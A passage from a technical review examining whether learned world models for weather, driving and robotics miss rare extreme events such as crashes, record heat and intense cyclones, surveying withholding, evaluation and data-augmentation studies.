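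These results deserve more caution than those for FourCastNet. Tsao and colleagues did not report how a version trained on all the storms performed on the same 96 windows, so the effect of withholding the extreme storms is unknown. Their methods also do not describe the training run without those storms. Elsewhere in the paper, a test of flood coverage uses altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output, and a comparison with another rainfall model uses constructed examples. The withheld-storm figures may well be sound, but an independent replication would be valuable.

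River forecasting offers a more established counterexample. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict daily river flow in 498 American basins from the weather of the past year. In one test, they trained it only on years without a flood above the five-year level, which a river exceeds about once in five years. On larger floods, the network still had smaller errors than a traditional model fitted to the same years. It also did better than the US National Water Model, except on floods between the 25-year and 100-year levels, where the national model was slightly better. The national model's developers, however, had not excluded extreme years when they tuned it.

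Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the design with 531 basins, using 9,489 years of river records for training and 3,429 for testing. For floods above the 50-year level, typical errors in peak flow were close to 60%. A neural network, a traditional model and a hybrid of the two did about equally badly, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues judged none of them satisfactory.

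The river experiments may not test extrapolation alone. Both groups trained a single network on all the basins together but set the flood limit separately for each river. The same flow per unit of basin area could be a 50-year flood in a dry basin and ordinary in a wet one. The network might therefore have learned about large flows from other rivers, which would be translocation.

### Why the results differ

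StormGen and FourCastNet had different tasks, and at least four differences could explain why one produced withheld extremes and the other did not.

The severity setting is probably the most important. A user told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme without being told. Similarly, asking a driving world model for a crash is different from waiting to see whether it produces one. Success at the first task is weak evidence of how often the model would produce crashes unprompted. Tsao and colleagues warn that StormGen's frequencies need correction before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

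The opening rainfall also gave StormGen information about each withheld storm. This can't be the whole explanation, because FourCastNet received a complete description of the atmosphere and still predicted that very strong cyclones would weaken.

The result also depends on which quantity is tested. A storm can last longer than any in the training data by adding more hours of familiar rain, but a cyclone can't reach a record low pressure by repeating what weaker cyclones do. The boundary for StormGen applied to combinations of duration and peak, so long, moderate storms and short, violent ones could have remained in the training data. The model would then only have had to combine them. The river networks also had an easier task because they received the extreme rainfall as an input and only had to convert it into flow.

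Finally, StormGen's scenarios are useful to a flood planner even if only a third of them resemble the real storm, whereas a forecaster using FourCastNet needs most of the ensemble to be close. FourCastNet also predicts in six-hour steps, so any bias towards storm strengths seen in training acts again at every step, while StormGen generates the whole storm at once.

Long simulations can also produce events outside the range of a model's training data without any severity setting. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) reports that a climate model emulator produced extremes outside the range of ERA5 in 10,560 years of simulated weather. However, no events were withheld from training, and values above the previous maximum may not occur at the right rate.

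### Severity cuts and plausibility filters

All these researchers chose which events to withhold by severity, not by a plausibility score. The cyclones that Sun and colleagues deleted were real, so deleting them had none of the benefit that a plausibility filter gets from removing tracking errors. The weather experiments measure what a model loses without real extremes in its training data, but not whether a filter does more harm than good overall.

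These experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether a filter removes all events of a kind or only some. FourCastNet failed when its training data had no strong tropical cyclones and partly succeeded when the data included some from another ocean. Because the remaining storms were also in a different place, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. A better test would delete 50%, 80% and 95% of strong cyclones at random and compare the results.

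On this evidence, filtering by a fixed physical limit is more worrying than filtering by an imperfect quality check. If a pedestrian speed limit like Islam and Das's were also used to filter data from another city, adding that data would not help, because no record of a person thrown at speed would remain for translocation. A filter for blurred images would probably reject many crashes too, but some crashes are filmed in good light by a steady camera, and a model could learn from those.

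The remaining events also have to resemble the withheld ones in relevant ways. FourCastNet did not learn about tropical cyclones from midlatitude storms, even though their pressures were low enough. For the same reason, emergency stops might be a poor substitute for collisions, and a model might learn little about collisions with pedestrians from collisions between cars. To check whether a filter has left enough hazards, a developer should therefore count them by type as well as in total.

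### The nearest driving experiment

Nobody seems to have published a full equivalent of the FourCastNet experiment for a driving or robotics world model, although a company may have run one privately. The nearest driving study, *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), used models that predict the paths of road users. It gave each of about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset a risk score. *SafeShift* based the score on measures such as acceleration and time to collision, and on what would have happened if a road user had carried on at the same speed instead of reacting. It withheld the riskiest 20% of scenes and trained two prediction models on the rest.

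One of these models, MTR, had a collision rate of 0.044 per predicted path on ordinary scenes and 0.100 on the withheld ones. Its average position error rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres. As with FourCastNet, a standard accuracy measure barely reflected the model's problems on dangerous cases.

However, the withheld scenes were also harder. Even the recorded paths, which involve no prediction, had a collision rate of 0.017 in those scenes, compared with 0.005 in ordinary ones. Stoler and colleagues did not test a model trained on all kinds of scenes on the same risky 20%, so their results don't show how much of the rise from 0.044 to 0.100 came from withholding those scenes and how much came from their difficulty.

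They also trained MTR on a random 80% of scenes, including risky ones, and its collision rate on the remaining 20% was 0.061. Weighting the two rates from the withholding test by the share of each kind of scene gives 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100, or about 0.055. The model trained without the riskiest scenes therefore did no worse on a typical mix of traffic. The calculation is approximate because the published rates are averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but it suggests that harder scenes account for most of the rise.

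Stoler and colleagues counted a collision when a predicted path ran into the recorded path of another road user. Most of these collisions never happened, so a high collision rate mainly indicates poor prediction. A model that is blind to hazards makes the opposite error, generating a safe ending where a real crash occurred, and the collision rate does not measure this.

A driving experiment as informative as the one on cyclones would train the same video model separately on all available clips, on those clips without the crashes, and on a control set with the same number of ordinary clips removed instead. A fourth version, trained without the clips that a real plausibility filter rejects, would measure the filter's effect, including any benefit from removing errors. The researchers would then test all four versions on recordings of later crashes, and on harmless scenes to check for false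 alarms.

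## Tests of trained models on real accidents and record weather

Researchers can test a trained model on recorded disasters without retraining it. They give it the situation shortly before a crash or a heatwave and compare its prediction with what happened. This takes much less computation than a withholding experiment and shows directly whether the model misses the hazard. It is less useful for explaining why, because the models compared in these tests usually differ in several ways.

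### One hundred crashes

The 100 crash scenes used earlier to explain collision recall come from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, published in November 2026. Vista, GEM and the Wisconsin model, which was trained partly on accident videos, all build on Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator.

Each model generated four videos per scene, starting about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. It received one camera frame and the filming car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. People watched the videos in random order, without knowing which model had made them, and recorded whether each contained a collision. The supplement doesn't give the number of labellers or how often they agreed.

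The start times depend on the collision times recorded in MM-AU, the accident dataset that supplied the scenes. Five volunteers marked the times in each video, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged their answers in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, so some start times may be a few frames early or late.

Vista and GEM generated collisions more often when they started closer to impact, but the share stayed low throughout. The table gives the results for the starting point closest to impact and for the study's other tests.

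| Test | Vista | GEM | Wisconsin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact: videos with a collision | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Harmless clips from the accident collection: videos with a collision | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Harmless clips from nuScenes, an ordinary driving dataset: videos with a collision | 1% at most | 1% at most | 1% at most |
| Average NAVSIM score of the chosen path | 0.637 | Not tested | 0.783 |
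| Dummy not yet crossing: correct choice (drive on) | 100% | Not tested | 90% |
| Dummy crossing: correct choice (brake) | 30% | Not tested | 100% |

The gap in the first row is too large to be due to chance. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 16% for Vista, 7% to 20% for GEM and 78% to 92% for the Wisconsin model. The difference in false collisions is much less certain, because it is only four clips out of 50 compared with one.

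The videos generated by Vista and GEM avoided the crashes in several ways. Most often, the filming car left its prescribed path, for example by slowing or stopping. In another common type, the other vehicle moved in step with the filming car, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze or broke down. These two types cover nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In about another quarter, the other road user swerved, changed speed or faded from view. For example, when a van crossed in front of the filming car, the van vanished in Vista's video and the filming car stopped in GEM's. In a scene from a real rear-end collision, the car in front kept pace in Vista's video and accelerated away in GEM's.

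Some of these videos may reflect poor image generation more than a bias towards safe endings. A frozen or degraded video contains no collision, but that doesn't mean the model predicted a safe outcome.

Developers have sometimes treated an avoided crash as a sign of quality. In *Vista*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the filming car drive on at a crossroads, and the model generated a passing car that stopped to avoid it. They present this as a successful prediction of what an abnormal action would cause. They may well be right, since many drivers would stop, but the 100 crash scenes suggest that Vista also generates such endings when nobody actually stopped in time. They also asked people to compare Vista with other video models, and encouraged them to consider whether road users obeyed traffic rules and behaved safely. Raters could therefore have preferred an unrealistic escape to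 a realistic crash. These ratings didn't affect Vista's training, but a developer who used similar ones to filter data would remove crashes along with badly generated motion.

### Repeated rollouts and near misses

Each model generated only one video for each scene and starting point, so Vista's 9% doesn't show how its chance of generating a collision varies between scenes. Vista might have a 9% chance in every scene. Generating 50 videos per scene would then produce at least one collision in about 99% of scenes, and an engineer who watched them all would usually see the danger. Or Vista might always generate the collision in nine scenes and never in the other 91, in which case extra videos would not help. Generating 50 videos per scene would show which of these is closer to the truth.

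The false-collision test also lacks a deliberate sample of the hardest cases, near misses, such as when a van pulls out and the driver stops just in time. The harmless clips from the accident collection come from the earliest part of each video, before anything abnormal happened, and the nuScenes clips show routine driving. A model that generated a crash whenever a clip showed danger could therefore score well on both tests.

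Suppose 100 dangerous situations lead to ten crashes and 90 narrow escapes. A model that generated a collision in 86% of them, however they really ended, would produce 86 crashes instead of ten. It would greatly overestimate P(*H* | *D*), the chance of harm after a dangerous lead-up. The Wisconsin model could plausibly make this error, because the researchers repeated some clips to balance the training mix, and about 41% of the resulting samples showed crashes. The study shows that the model can tell an imminent crash from ordinary traffic, but not that it gets the chance of a crash right.

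### Choosing between paths

The Wisconsin group also tested whether more realistic crash predictions lead to better decisions. Their system generates a four-second video for each possible path and gives it a reward modelled on the NAVSIM score:

*R* = *S* × (5 *TTC* + 5 *P* + 2 *C*) / 12.

An object detector finds other road users in the generated frames, and the system estimates how close the car comes to them. If the car comes within half a metre after *t* seconds, *S* is *t*/8, and otherwise it is 1. Coming that close after one second therefore limits the whole reward to 0.125. *TTC* falls if the car comes within a metre, and it falls further the sooner this happens. *C* measures comfort. *P* normally rewards progress, but it rewards slowing down if the model's video of the car carrying on shows it coming close to another road user.

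A model that misses a hazard therefore distorts the reward in two ways. If it makes a pedestrian vanish, the detector finds nobody, so *S* stays at 1 for a dangerous path, and *P* also penalizes braking as a loss of progress. In one scene with a pedestrian dummy crossing, driving on received a reward of 0.06 and braking 0.98 when the system used the Wisconsin model's videos. With Vista's videos, driving on received 0.75 and braking 0.59, so the system chose to drive on.

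For the NAVSIM test, the researchers picked 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies produced a path scoring above 0.9 and the other a path scoring below 0.2. Each policy had the better path in half the scenes. Choosing between the paths at random would give an average score of about 0.48 to 0.58, while always choosing the better one would give 0.959. Judging by the averages in the table, the Wisconsin model led to the better path in very roughly 80% of scenes and Vista in 60%. This is a clear improvement, but there would be much less to gain on ordinary scenes, where both policies usually do well.

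The dummy tests are closer to real use, but much smaller. The researchers made six recordings on two days in February and March 2026, with a dummy on a wheeled cart crossing in front of a van. They varied the dummy's clothing and whether there was snow, and in half of the recordings the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. The van reached only about 7 to 14 km/h. From each recording, the researchers chose five frames before the crossing and five during it. Vista was correct in 39 of the 60 frames and the Wisconsin model in 57, although frames from the same recording are too similar to count as independent tests. In all three of its errors, the Wisconsin model braked too early, in the last frame before the dummy began to cross.

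These planning tests partly address the concern about near misses. Braking would not have scored 0.98 if the model predicted a crash in every dangerous scene regardless of what the van did, so its predictions evidently depend on the van's path. The model may still overestimate the chance of a crash when the outcome depends on another driver's reaction. The tests did not cover this case because the dummy could not react.

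### Other differences between the models

The researchers attribute the failures of Vista and GEM to survivorship bias in driving data. Accident videos are the most obvious difference between those models and their own, but there are several others.

GEM was trained on some accident footage. *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,211 hours of driving video, including 13.9 hours from DoTA and 6.25 hours from the Car Crash Dataset, both of which focus on accidents. MM-AU also draws on these two datasets, so GEM may have been trained on some of the test scenes. Yet it generated a collision in only 12% of all the test scenes. Accident footage made up about 0.6% of GEM's driving hours, while crash clips made up 41% of the Wisconsin model's mix. GEM apparently had too little accident footage to generate collisions reliably, though how it learned from that footage may matter as much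 as the amount.

Weak path control may account for some of the missed crashes, though it can't explain why a van vanished or a car in front sped away. In a test on nuScenes, giving GEM the true path reduced its average position error only from 3.24 to 3.07 metres. Hassan and colleagues explain that the direction is usually obvious in such short clips. On 50 clips where it wasn't obvious, the true path reduced the error from 3.59 to 2.85 metres. A model that follows its path this loosely could still miss a crash by drifting off course. Comparing how far each model drifted in the crash scenes and the harmless clips would show whether danger made the drift worse.

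Vista was also at a disadvantage because it received only one frame, while Gao and colleagues designed it to take up to three. In their tests on nuScenes, its path error was 1.56 metres with one frame and 0.84 metres with three, although the difference on Waymo footage was small. The crash comparison treated all models equally, but Vista might have scored higher with three frames.

The timing of the path may have favoured the Wisconsin model. Its videos run at about six frames per second, and it receives the car's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. In a video that starts half a second before impact, the first of these positions comes about 0.8 seconds after the start, so all four describe the car's movement after the crash. A model trained on crash videos could learn that a sudden halt in the path often means an impact, whereas a model trained on ordinary driving would probably treat it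 as hard braking. Some of the 86% may come from this clue, which a developer planning a future journey would not have. The NAVSIM and dummy tests don't have this problem, because none of their paths recorded the effects of a crash.

Vista and GEM also trained on video at ten frames per second. If they treated the same four positions as coming from video at that rate, the car would seem to travel at about 1.7 times its real speed. The paper describes no correction for this, and the effect on the number of collisions is hard to predict.

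The Wisconsin model also differs in its training objective, which gives extra weight to other road users. The researchers trained a version without the extra weight, but measured only how closely other road users followed prescribed movements. The weighted version did better, especially for pedestrians. They didn't report how often the unweighted version generated a collision in the 100 crash scenes.

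No version of the model was trained without the accident videos. Training took about 187 hours on eight graphics processors, so another run on ordinary driving alone would have taken about eight days on the same machines. If that version had also generated collisions in around 10% of scenes, the case for the accident videos would have been much stronger.

The training accidents came from the same collection as the test accidents, although from separate videos, so the model could also have learned the camera angles and picture quality typical of crash compilations. The low false-collision rate on harmless MM-AU clips and the dummy tests, which used a different camera, are evidence against this being the main explanation. But nobody has tested the model's collision recall on accidents from an independent source.

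The accident videos probably helped a great deal. Most of the other differences seem too small to raise a score from around 10% to 86%, and the planning results also suggest that the videos helped. However, this evidence concerns accidents that ordinary driving logs lack rather than accidents that a filter deleted.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather models allow a much larger test of the same kind. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for every temperature or wind speed over land, excluding Antarctica, that broke the local record for its calendar month. They based the existing records on ERA5 data for 1979–2017, which nearly matches the AI models' training period. In 2020 they found 162,751 record-breaking values for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. These counts exceed the number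 of separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells on several days.

Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, were generally more accurate on ordinary weather than HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. On record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths, and its lead was greatest in the first few days. The results were similar for 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

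The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had what Zhang and colleagues call a soft cap. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by far less.

Most of these were only local records. A temperature that breaks the July record in Siberia may be common in Spain, so the training data often included equally hot weather somewhere else. The models could in principle have used those examples, much as GraphCast seems to have used heavy rain elsewhere to predict the Dubai storm. The results suggest that such transfer is often incomplete.

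The AI models also predicted too few records, but they did not necessarily underestimate the probability of records. All three produce a single forecast that tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of a record on each of ten days, about three records will occur, but a model that forecasts the average temperature might predict none, even if it has learned the chances correctly. This smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because it should matter least in short forecasts, when the weather is least uncertain, and the AI models were furthest behind HRES in those forecasts.

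A model that predicts disaster every day will score well if it is tested only on disasters that occurred. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES and a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. HRES also had the better balance of hits and false alarms. Collision recall has the same weakness. An equivalent check would be to collect all the videos in which a driving model generated a collision from ordinary logs and count how many of those situations really ended in one.

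The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, possibly because they learned from the same data. Checking one learned simulator against another may therefore falsely reassure a developer if both were trained on similar logs.

### A more favourable result for cyclones

The October 2026 evaluation by Chalumeau and colleagues covered 178 tropical cyclones and was more favourable to AI. It tested newer models that produce ensembles. It compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, and used FGN and an operational version of GenCast for 53 storms from 2025.

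Each ensemble was scored by how much probability it placed around the storm's true position. FGN did best, beating the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the scored 2025 storms. GenCast beat the same ensemble on 78% of those storms and 68% of the earlier ones, and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58% of the earlier ones. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure most accurately. The physics-based ensemble had changed between the two periods, so the figures don't show how much the AI models themselves had improved.

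But the AI models still tended to underestimate peak winds in 2025, especially in the early and middle parts of the forecasts. Their ensembles were also too narrow, and the strongest winds in the comparison data exceeded those in every member more often than they should have. Sometimes no member showed the worst case, which is a serious weakness in a safety check because an engineer might accept an average forecast that is too mild only if some members do show it.

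The storms nevertheless had a realistic structure. In a cyclone, stronger winds go with lower central pressure, and this relationship was almost as close in the AI forecasts as in the comparison data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, against −0.88). A plausibility check on this relationship could therefore pass a storm that is much too weak.

FGN and operational GenCast were trained first on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then on the European centre's operational data, which has stronger ones. Their storms remained closer to those in ERA5 than to those in the operational data. Chalumeau and colleagues warn that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 was the cause. If it was, a short final round of training on better data may not undo what a model learned first.

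The two weather studies agree that AI models underestimate intensity. They reach different verdicts mostly because they tested different things. A cyclone's position depends mostly on ordinary large-scale winds, whereas a record is extreme by definition. The cyclone study included every storm of hurricane strength, and many were probably no stronger than storms in the training data. Its models were also newer, and they were ensembles, which predict a range of outcomes. The studies don't show that ensembles have solved the problem of records, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test ensembles and Chalumeau and colleagues didn't select storms that broke records.

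Even on position, AI models aren't always more accurate than physics-based ones. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, another cyclone benchmark from 2026, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. Their own study covers only storms that are known to have formed, so it can't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never appear.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

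These results establish blindness in several widely used driving and weather models, but they don't show which of the four causes described earlier is responsible.

GEM may have missed crashes because accidents made up less than 1% of its driving footage, or because dangerous situations in the rest of its data nearly always ended safely. Its training objective may also have given too little weight to the small part of the picture where the crash happens. Filtering may have contributed too, since Hassan and colleagues removed clips with heavy blur or poor camera quality, which could include violent impacts. Any of these explanations, or a mixture of them, could explain the 12% result.

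Further tests of the finished model can narrow the possibilities, for example by prescribing the other vehicle's movement. When the researchers used the Wisconsin model's optional boxes to move vehicles sideways onto a collision course, the generated vehicles moved about 96% as far as instructed. If a model generates a convincing crash when the movement is prescribed but almost never otherwise, it has learned what a crash looks like but not when one is likely, and it might need only a better mix of existing data. If it fails even when the movement is prescribed, it may never have learned how objects move on impact, and examples of impacts would probably help.

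Neither result would show that a filter was the cause. A model trained without crash footage behaves the same way whether nobody recorded any crashes or its developers recorded them and deleted the clips. Telling these two cases apart requires the list of rejected clips.

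## Experiments that add dangerous events to the training data

Adding hazards to a model's training data is the reverse of a withholding experiment. If the model then predicts similar hazards much better, their absence probably contributed to its earlier failures. The experiment needs a control model trained on the same number of extra ordinary clips, because more data of any kind may help. Even with this control, an improvement doesn't show whether a filter had removed the missing hazards. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the added hazards are usually synthetic and may be poor examples.

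### Deliberate mistakes in a simulator

In *ReSim* (2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues trained a driving video model on real driving mixed with deliberate mistakes from the CARLA simulator. The mix contains 4 million clips from OpenDV (a large collection of online driving videos), 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips, or roughly 1% of all the clips, show hazardous driving.

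In each hazardous clip, a competent driving program drives for one second, then a crude rule takes over for the next four. The rule might steer the car 10 to 20 degrees off course, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and apply full throttle to hit the car in front.

ReSim receives the recording car's future path with every CARLA clip, but with only half of the NAVSIM clips. Yang and colleagues reason that nobody could tell from the earlier frames that the car was about to swerve off the road, and that unexplained swerves could interfere with what the model learns about normal driving. Given the path, the model learns what follows a dangerous action without learning that such actions are common. This only works for danger that the recording car causes, because its path doesn't explain why another driver pulls out.

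Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the CARLA clips and compared the two versions on 540 Waymo recordings. They used a separate network to estimate the car's path from each generated video, then measured how far that path was from the requested one. Adding the CARLA clips reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.86. The estimating network has an error of 0.58 even on real video, so the clips removed about half of the error above that level.

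For hazardous paths, 15 people each answered 40 questions comparing unlabelled videos from Vista, the full ReSim, and a version of ReSim trained without the simulated data. They chose the full ReSim most often, both for realism and for following the path. Yang and colleagues also used ReSim's videos to choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes. The average score was 74.1 with the full ReSim and 69.7 with the version trained without the simulated data. Always choosing the better policy would have given 94.2.

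These gains are consistent, but the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the hazardous clips. Removing the CARLA clips also removed the safe simulated driving and about half of the clips with accurate path labels. The extra labels could explain why ReSim improved on the Waymo paths, which come from ordinary driving. A version trained on 88,000 safe CARLA clips would be a better control. Yang and colleagues didn't test ReSim on recorded accidents, so its collision recall is unknown.

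### Hallucination as a coverage problem

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied rollouts that look convincing but depart from what would really happen. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

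The model failed in three ways. It sometimes redrew an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, for example by giving a new maze the walls of a maze from training. Its predictions sometimes didn't reflect the proposed action. Long rollouts sometimes drifted into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang developed three predictors of these errors, none of which needs labelled data. One converts the model's internal code for the next frame, *ẑ*, into a picture and back again, and measures how much the code changes:

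*u* = ‖*ẑ* − Encode(Decode(*ẑ*))‖.

The second score measures how much the model's estimate of the next frame shifts during the later steps of generating it. The third measures the disagreement between versions of the same frame generated from different random noise. Fast-moving scenes raise all three scores, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, each score had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the rollout.

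This correlation shows that the errors are predictable, but it doesn't establish their cause. The argument that poor data coverage causes them depends on other evidence. In four tasks that Hansen and Wang mapped, the first predictor's scores were highest in situations that rarely appear in the training data. Hansen and Wang also trained the model further on the existing data, sampling every task equally, because the 20 tasks with the most video had supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least had supplied 0.7%. Scores on all three predictors fell, and rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy. Some of this gain could come from the extra training itself.

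Equal sampling barely improved rollouts on the ten unseen tasks, because reweighting can't add examples that aren't in the data. Hansen and Wang then fine-tuned the model on 50 new recordings, or trajectories, per task. The table compares ways of collecting them. The middle column gives the picture accuracy of a rollout relative to repeating the last real frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

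| Recordings added for each unseen task | Rollout accuracy (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None, equal sampling of old tasks | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| 50 with no actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| 50 with random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| 50 chosen using the first error predictor | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| 50 by an expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| 50 by human players | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Even recordings in which no agent acted made the model's pictures far more accurate, but planning seemed to get worse. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the kind of data evidently matters as well as the amount. A developer who adds crash clips and gets more realistic-looking crashes should also check whether the model leads to better decisions.

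The study provides good evidence that gaps in the data cause many errors, at least for a fairly small model in simulated tasks. But it mostly concerns unfamiliar environments, and a rare hazard in a familiar street may be different. Two of the predictors measure how unstable or inconsistent the model's predictions are. If nearly every similar training clip ended safely, repeated rollouts might all end safely too, and both scores would stay low. So the predictors could miss survivorship bias, and Hansen and Wang did not test for it.

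### A cyclone database

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, provide stronger evidence from a working forecast system. They trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on global atmospheric analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

Earlier AI models were trained on many of the same cyclones, but with weakened winds. The analyses divide the atmosphere into squares about 28 kilometres wide, which blurs the strongest winds. The database gives experts' estimates of each storm's peak wind, so adding it is more like correcting smoothed records than restoring deleted ones.

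The database is about 10 megabytes, while the atmospheric data is about 20 terabytes. During training, Alet and colleagues gave errors in a cyclone's position, peak wind and central pressure ten times the weight of errors in most atmospheric variables. The weights aren't directly comparable, because cyclones occupy so little of the map. But a small collection of hazards can evidently have a large effect if the training objective weights it heavily enough.

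On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of peak wind were on average 3.75 knots (7 km/h) more accurate than those of HAFS, an American physics-based model designed for cyclones. Physics-based models took about ten years to improve by that much. At many forecast lengths, the model's probability forecasts of peak wind also had less than half the error, by a standard measure, of those from the European physics-based ensemble and GenCast. An average of several existing intensity models was still more accurate at long range.

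Alet and colleagues also tested forecasts of rapid intensification, when a cyclone's winds increase by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day. They used a score that penalizes false alarms:

score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The model's best score was 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for other leading models. At 0.5, hits equal misses and false alarms combined, so the model still makes many mistakes. But it did not score higher by predicting rapid intensification indiscriminately. Its probabilities roughly matched how often the event occurred, though they were slightly overconfident for the strongest winds.

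It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the database. Alet and colleagues had already corrected GenCast's winds with a formula that estimates wind speed from central pressure, so the new model did more than remove a simple bias. But it is also larger than GenCast and generates its ensembles differently, which could explain some of the improvement. In a test that isolated the cyclone data, the model trained with them forecast tracks at long range as accurately as the version without them did about six hours closer to the event. Alet and colleagues also credit the cyclone data with overcoming the intensity limits of models trained only on analyses.

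### Better policies

Developers can also use synthetic hazards to train a driving policy. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that runs a policy on recorded scenes and finds those where the policy's planned path would hit something or leave the road. It then reconstructs these scenes in 3D, uses a diffusion model to vary the movements of other road users, and trains the policy in the resulting scenes.

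The public test used NAVSIM's training scenes, which contain almost no near misses by human drivers. Among half of these scenes, the system still found 5,340 where the policy failed. Filtered data can therefore yield hazards, because a policy makes mistakes where a human driver had no trouble. But the system can't discover a type of danger that the logs don't contain.

The team then compared several kinds of further training on 288 rare four-second scenes. A run succeeded if the car avoided collisions and stayed on the road.

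| Further training | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive practice without generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The two controls, adding more ordinary driving and adding the recorded rare scenes, did not raise the success rate, but the full system cut failures from 26% to 11%. The policy trained on synthetic replays was nearly as safe but made much less progress, which would not show up in the success rate alone. It may have learned to hold back too often.

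Huawei applied the same method to a production system that had already trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. Collisions when another car cut in fell by 45.5% across 643 simulated tests, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in another set of rare scenarios. In about 200 kilometres of road tests, the new policy needed no safety interventions and the old policy needed one, but that distance is far too short to show a difference.

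All of these figures measure the policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the world model. The system steers its traffic model towards dangerous situations such as a sudden cut-in, and the results show that the traffic generated this way can be useful for training. They don't show how often the traffic model would generate such situations without steering, or whether its dangerous situations end in harm at a realistic rate. The public test also used the same simulator as the training, so anything the simulator omits or gets wrong affects both.

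Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also measured a policy's performance in *CorrectAD*. They identified the causes of a planner's collisions, then generated videos of similar situations to train it further. The planner's average collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Randomly duplicating existing clips gave 0.35%, so the extra volume did not explain the improvement. Videos from two older generators gave rates of 0.27% and 0.23%, so generator quality also mattered.

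The result can also depend on the policy. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that two planners trained on the same kind of synthetic hazards differed substantially in how well they handled new critical scenes. If a policy doesn't improve, the synthetic hazards may not be the cause.

### Crashes that behave wrongly

Adding synthetic crashes can teach a model false physics. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, built a set of 25,000 simulated and 12,000 real collision sequences to test for this. They reconstruct the vehicles' movements from a generated video and check, among other things, whether the crash conserves momentum. Their measure of error is

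*J* = |*p*_after − *p*_before| / Σ *m*|*v*_before|,

where *p* is the total momentum, and *m* and *v* are each vehicle's mass and velocity. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a stationary car of equal mass. If they lock together and move off at 7.5 metres per second, *J* is 0. If the first car stops dead and the second doesn't move, *J* is 1. However, *J* is also 0 if the first car passes through the second like a ghost, so the benchmark needs its other checks, including whether each vehicle keeps its identity and appearance.

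Chen and colleagues found that videos with high visual quality often contained severe physical errors. Their physical measures matched people's judgments of realism better than the usual visual scores did. Further training guided by these measures made the generated crashes more realistic, so adding crash data can fix some of the faults.

Drivers in synthetic crashes may also behave unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports emergency responses in 22% of its generated crashes, compared with 32% of real ones. When the generator had no real crash records, the figure was 12%. The records therefore halved the gap, but a model trained on the generated crashes could still underestimate how often drivers react.

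### Too many hazards

Developers usually add hazards at a much higher rate than they occur in reality, as in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. This helps the model learn how crashes unfold, but it can make crashes too likely in its rollouts.

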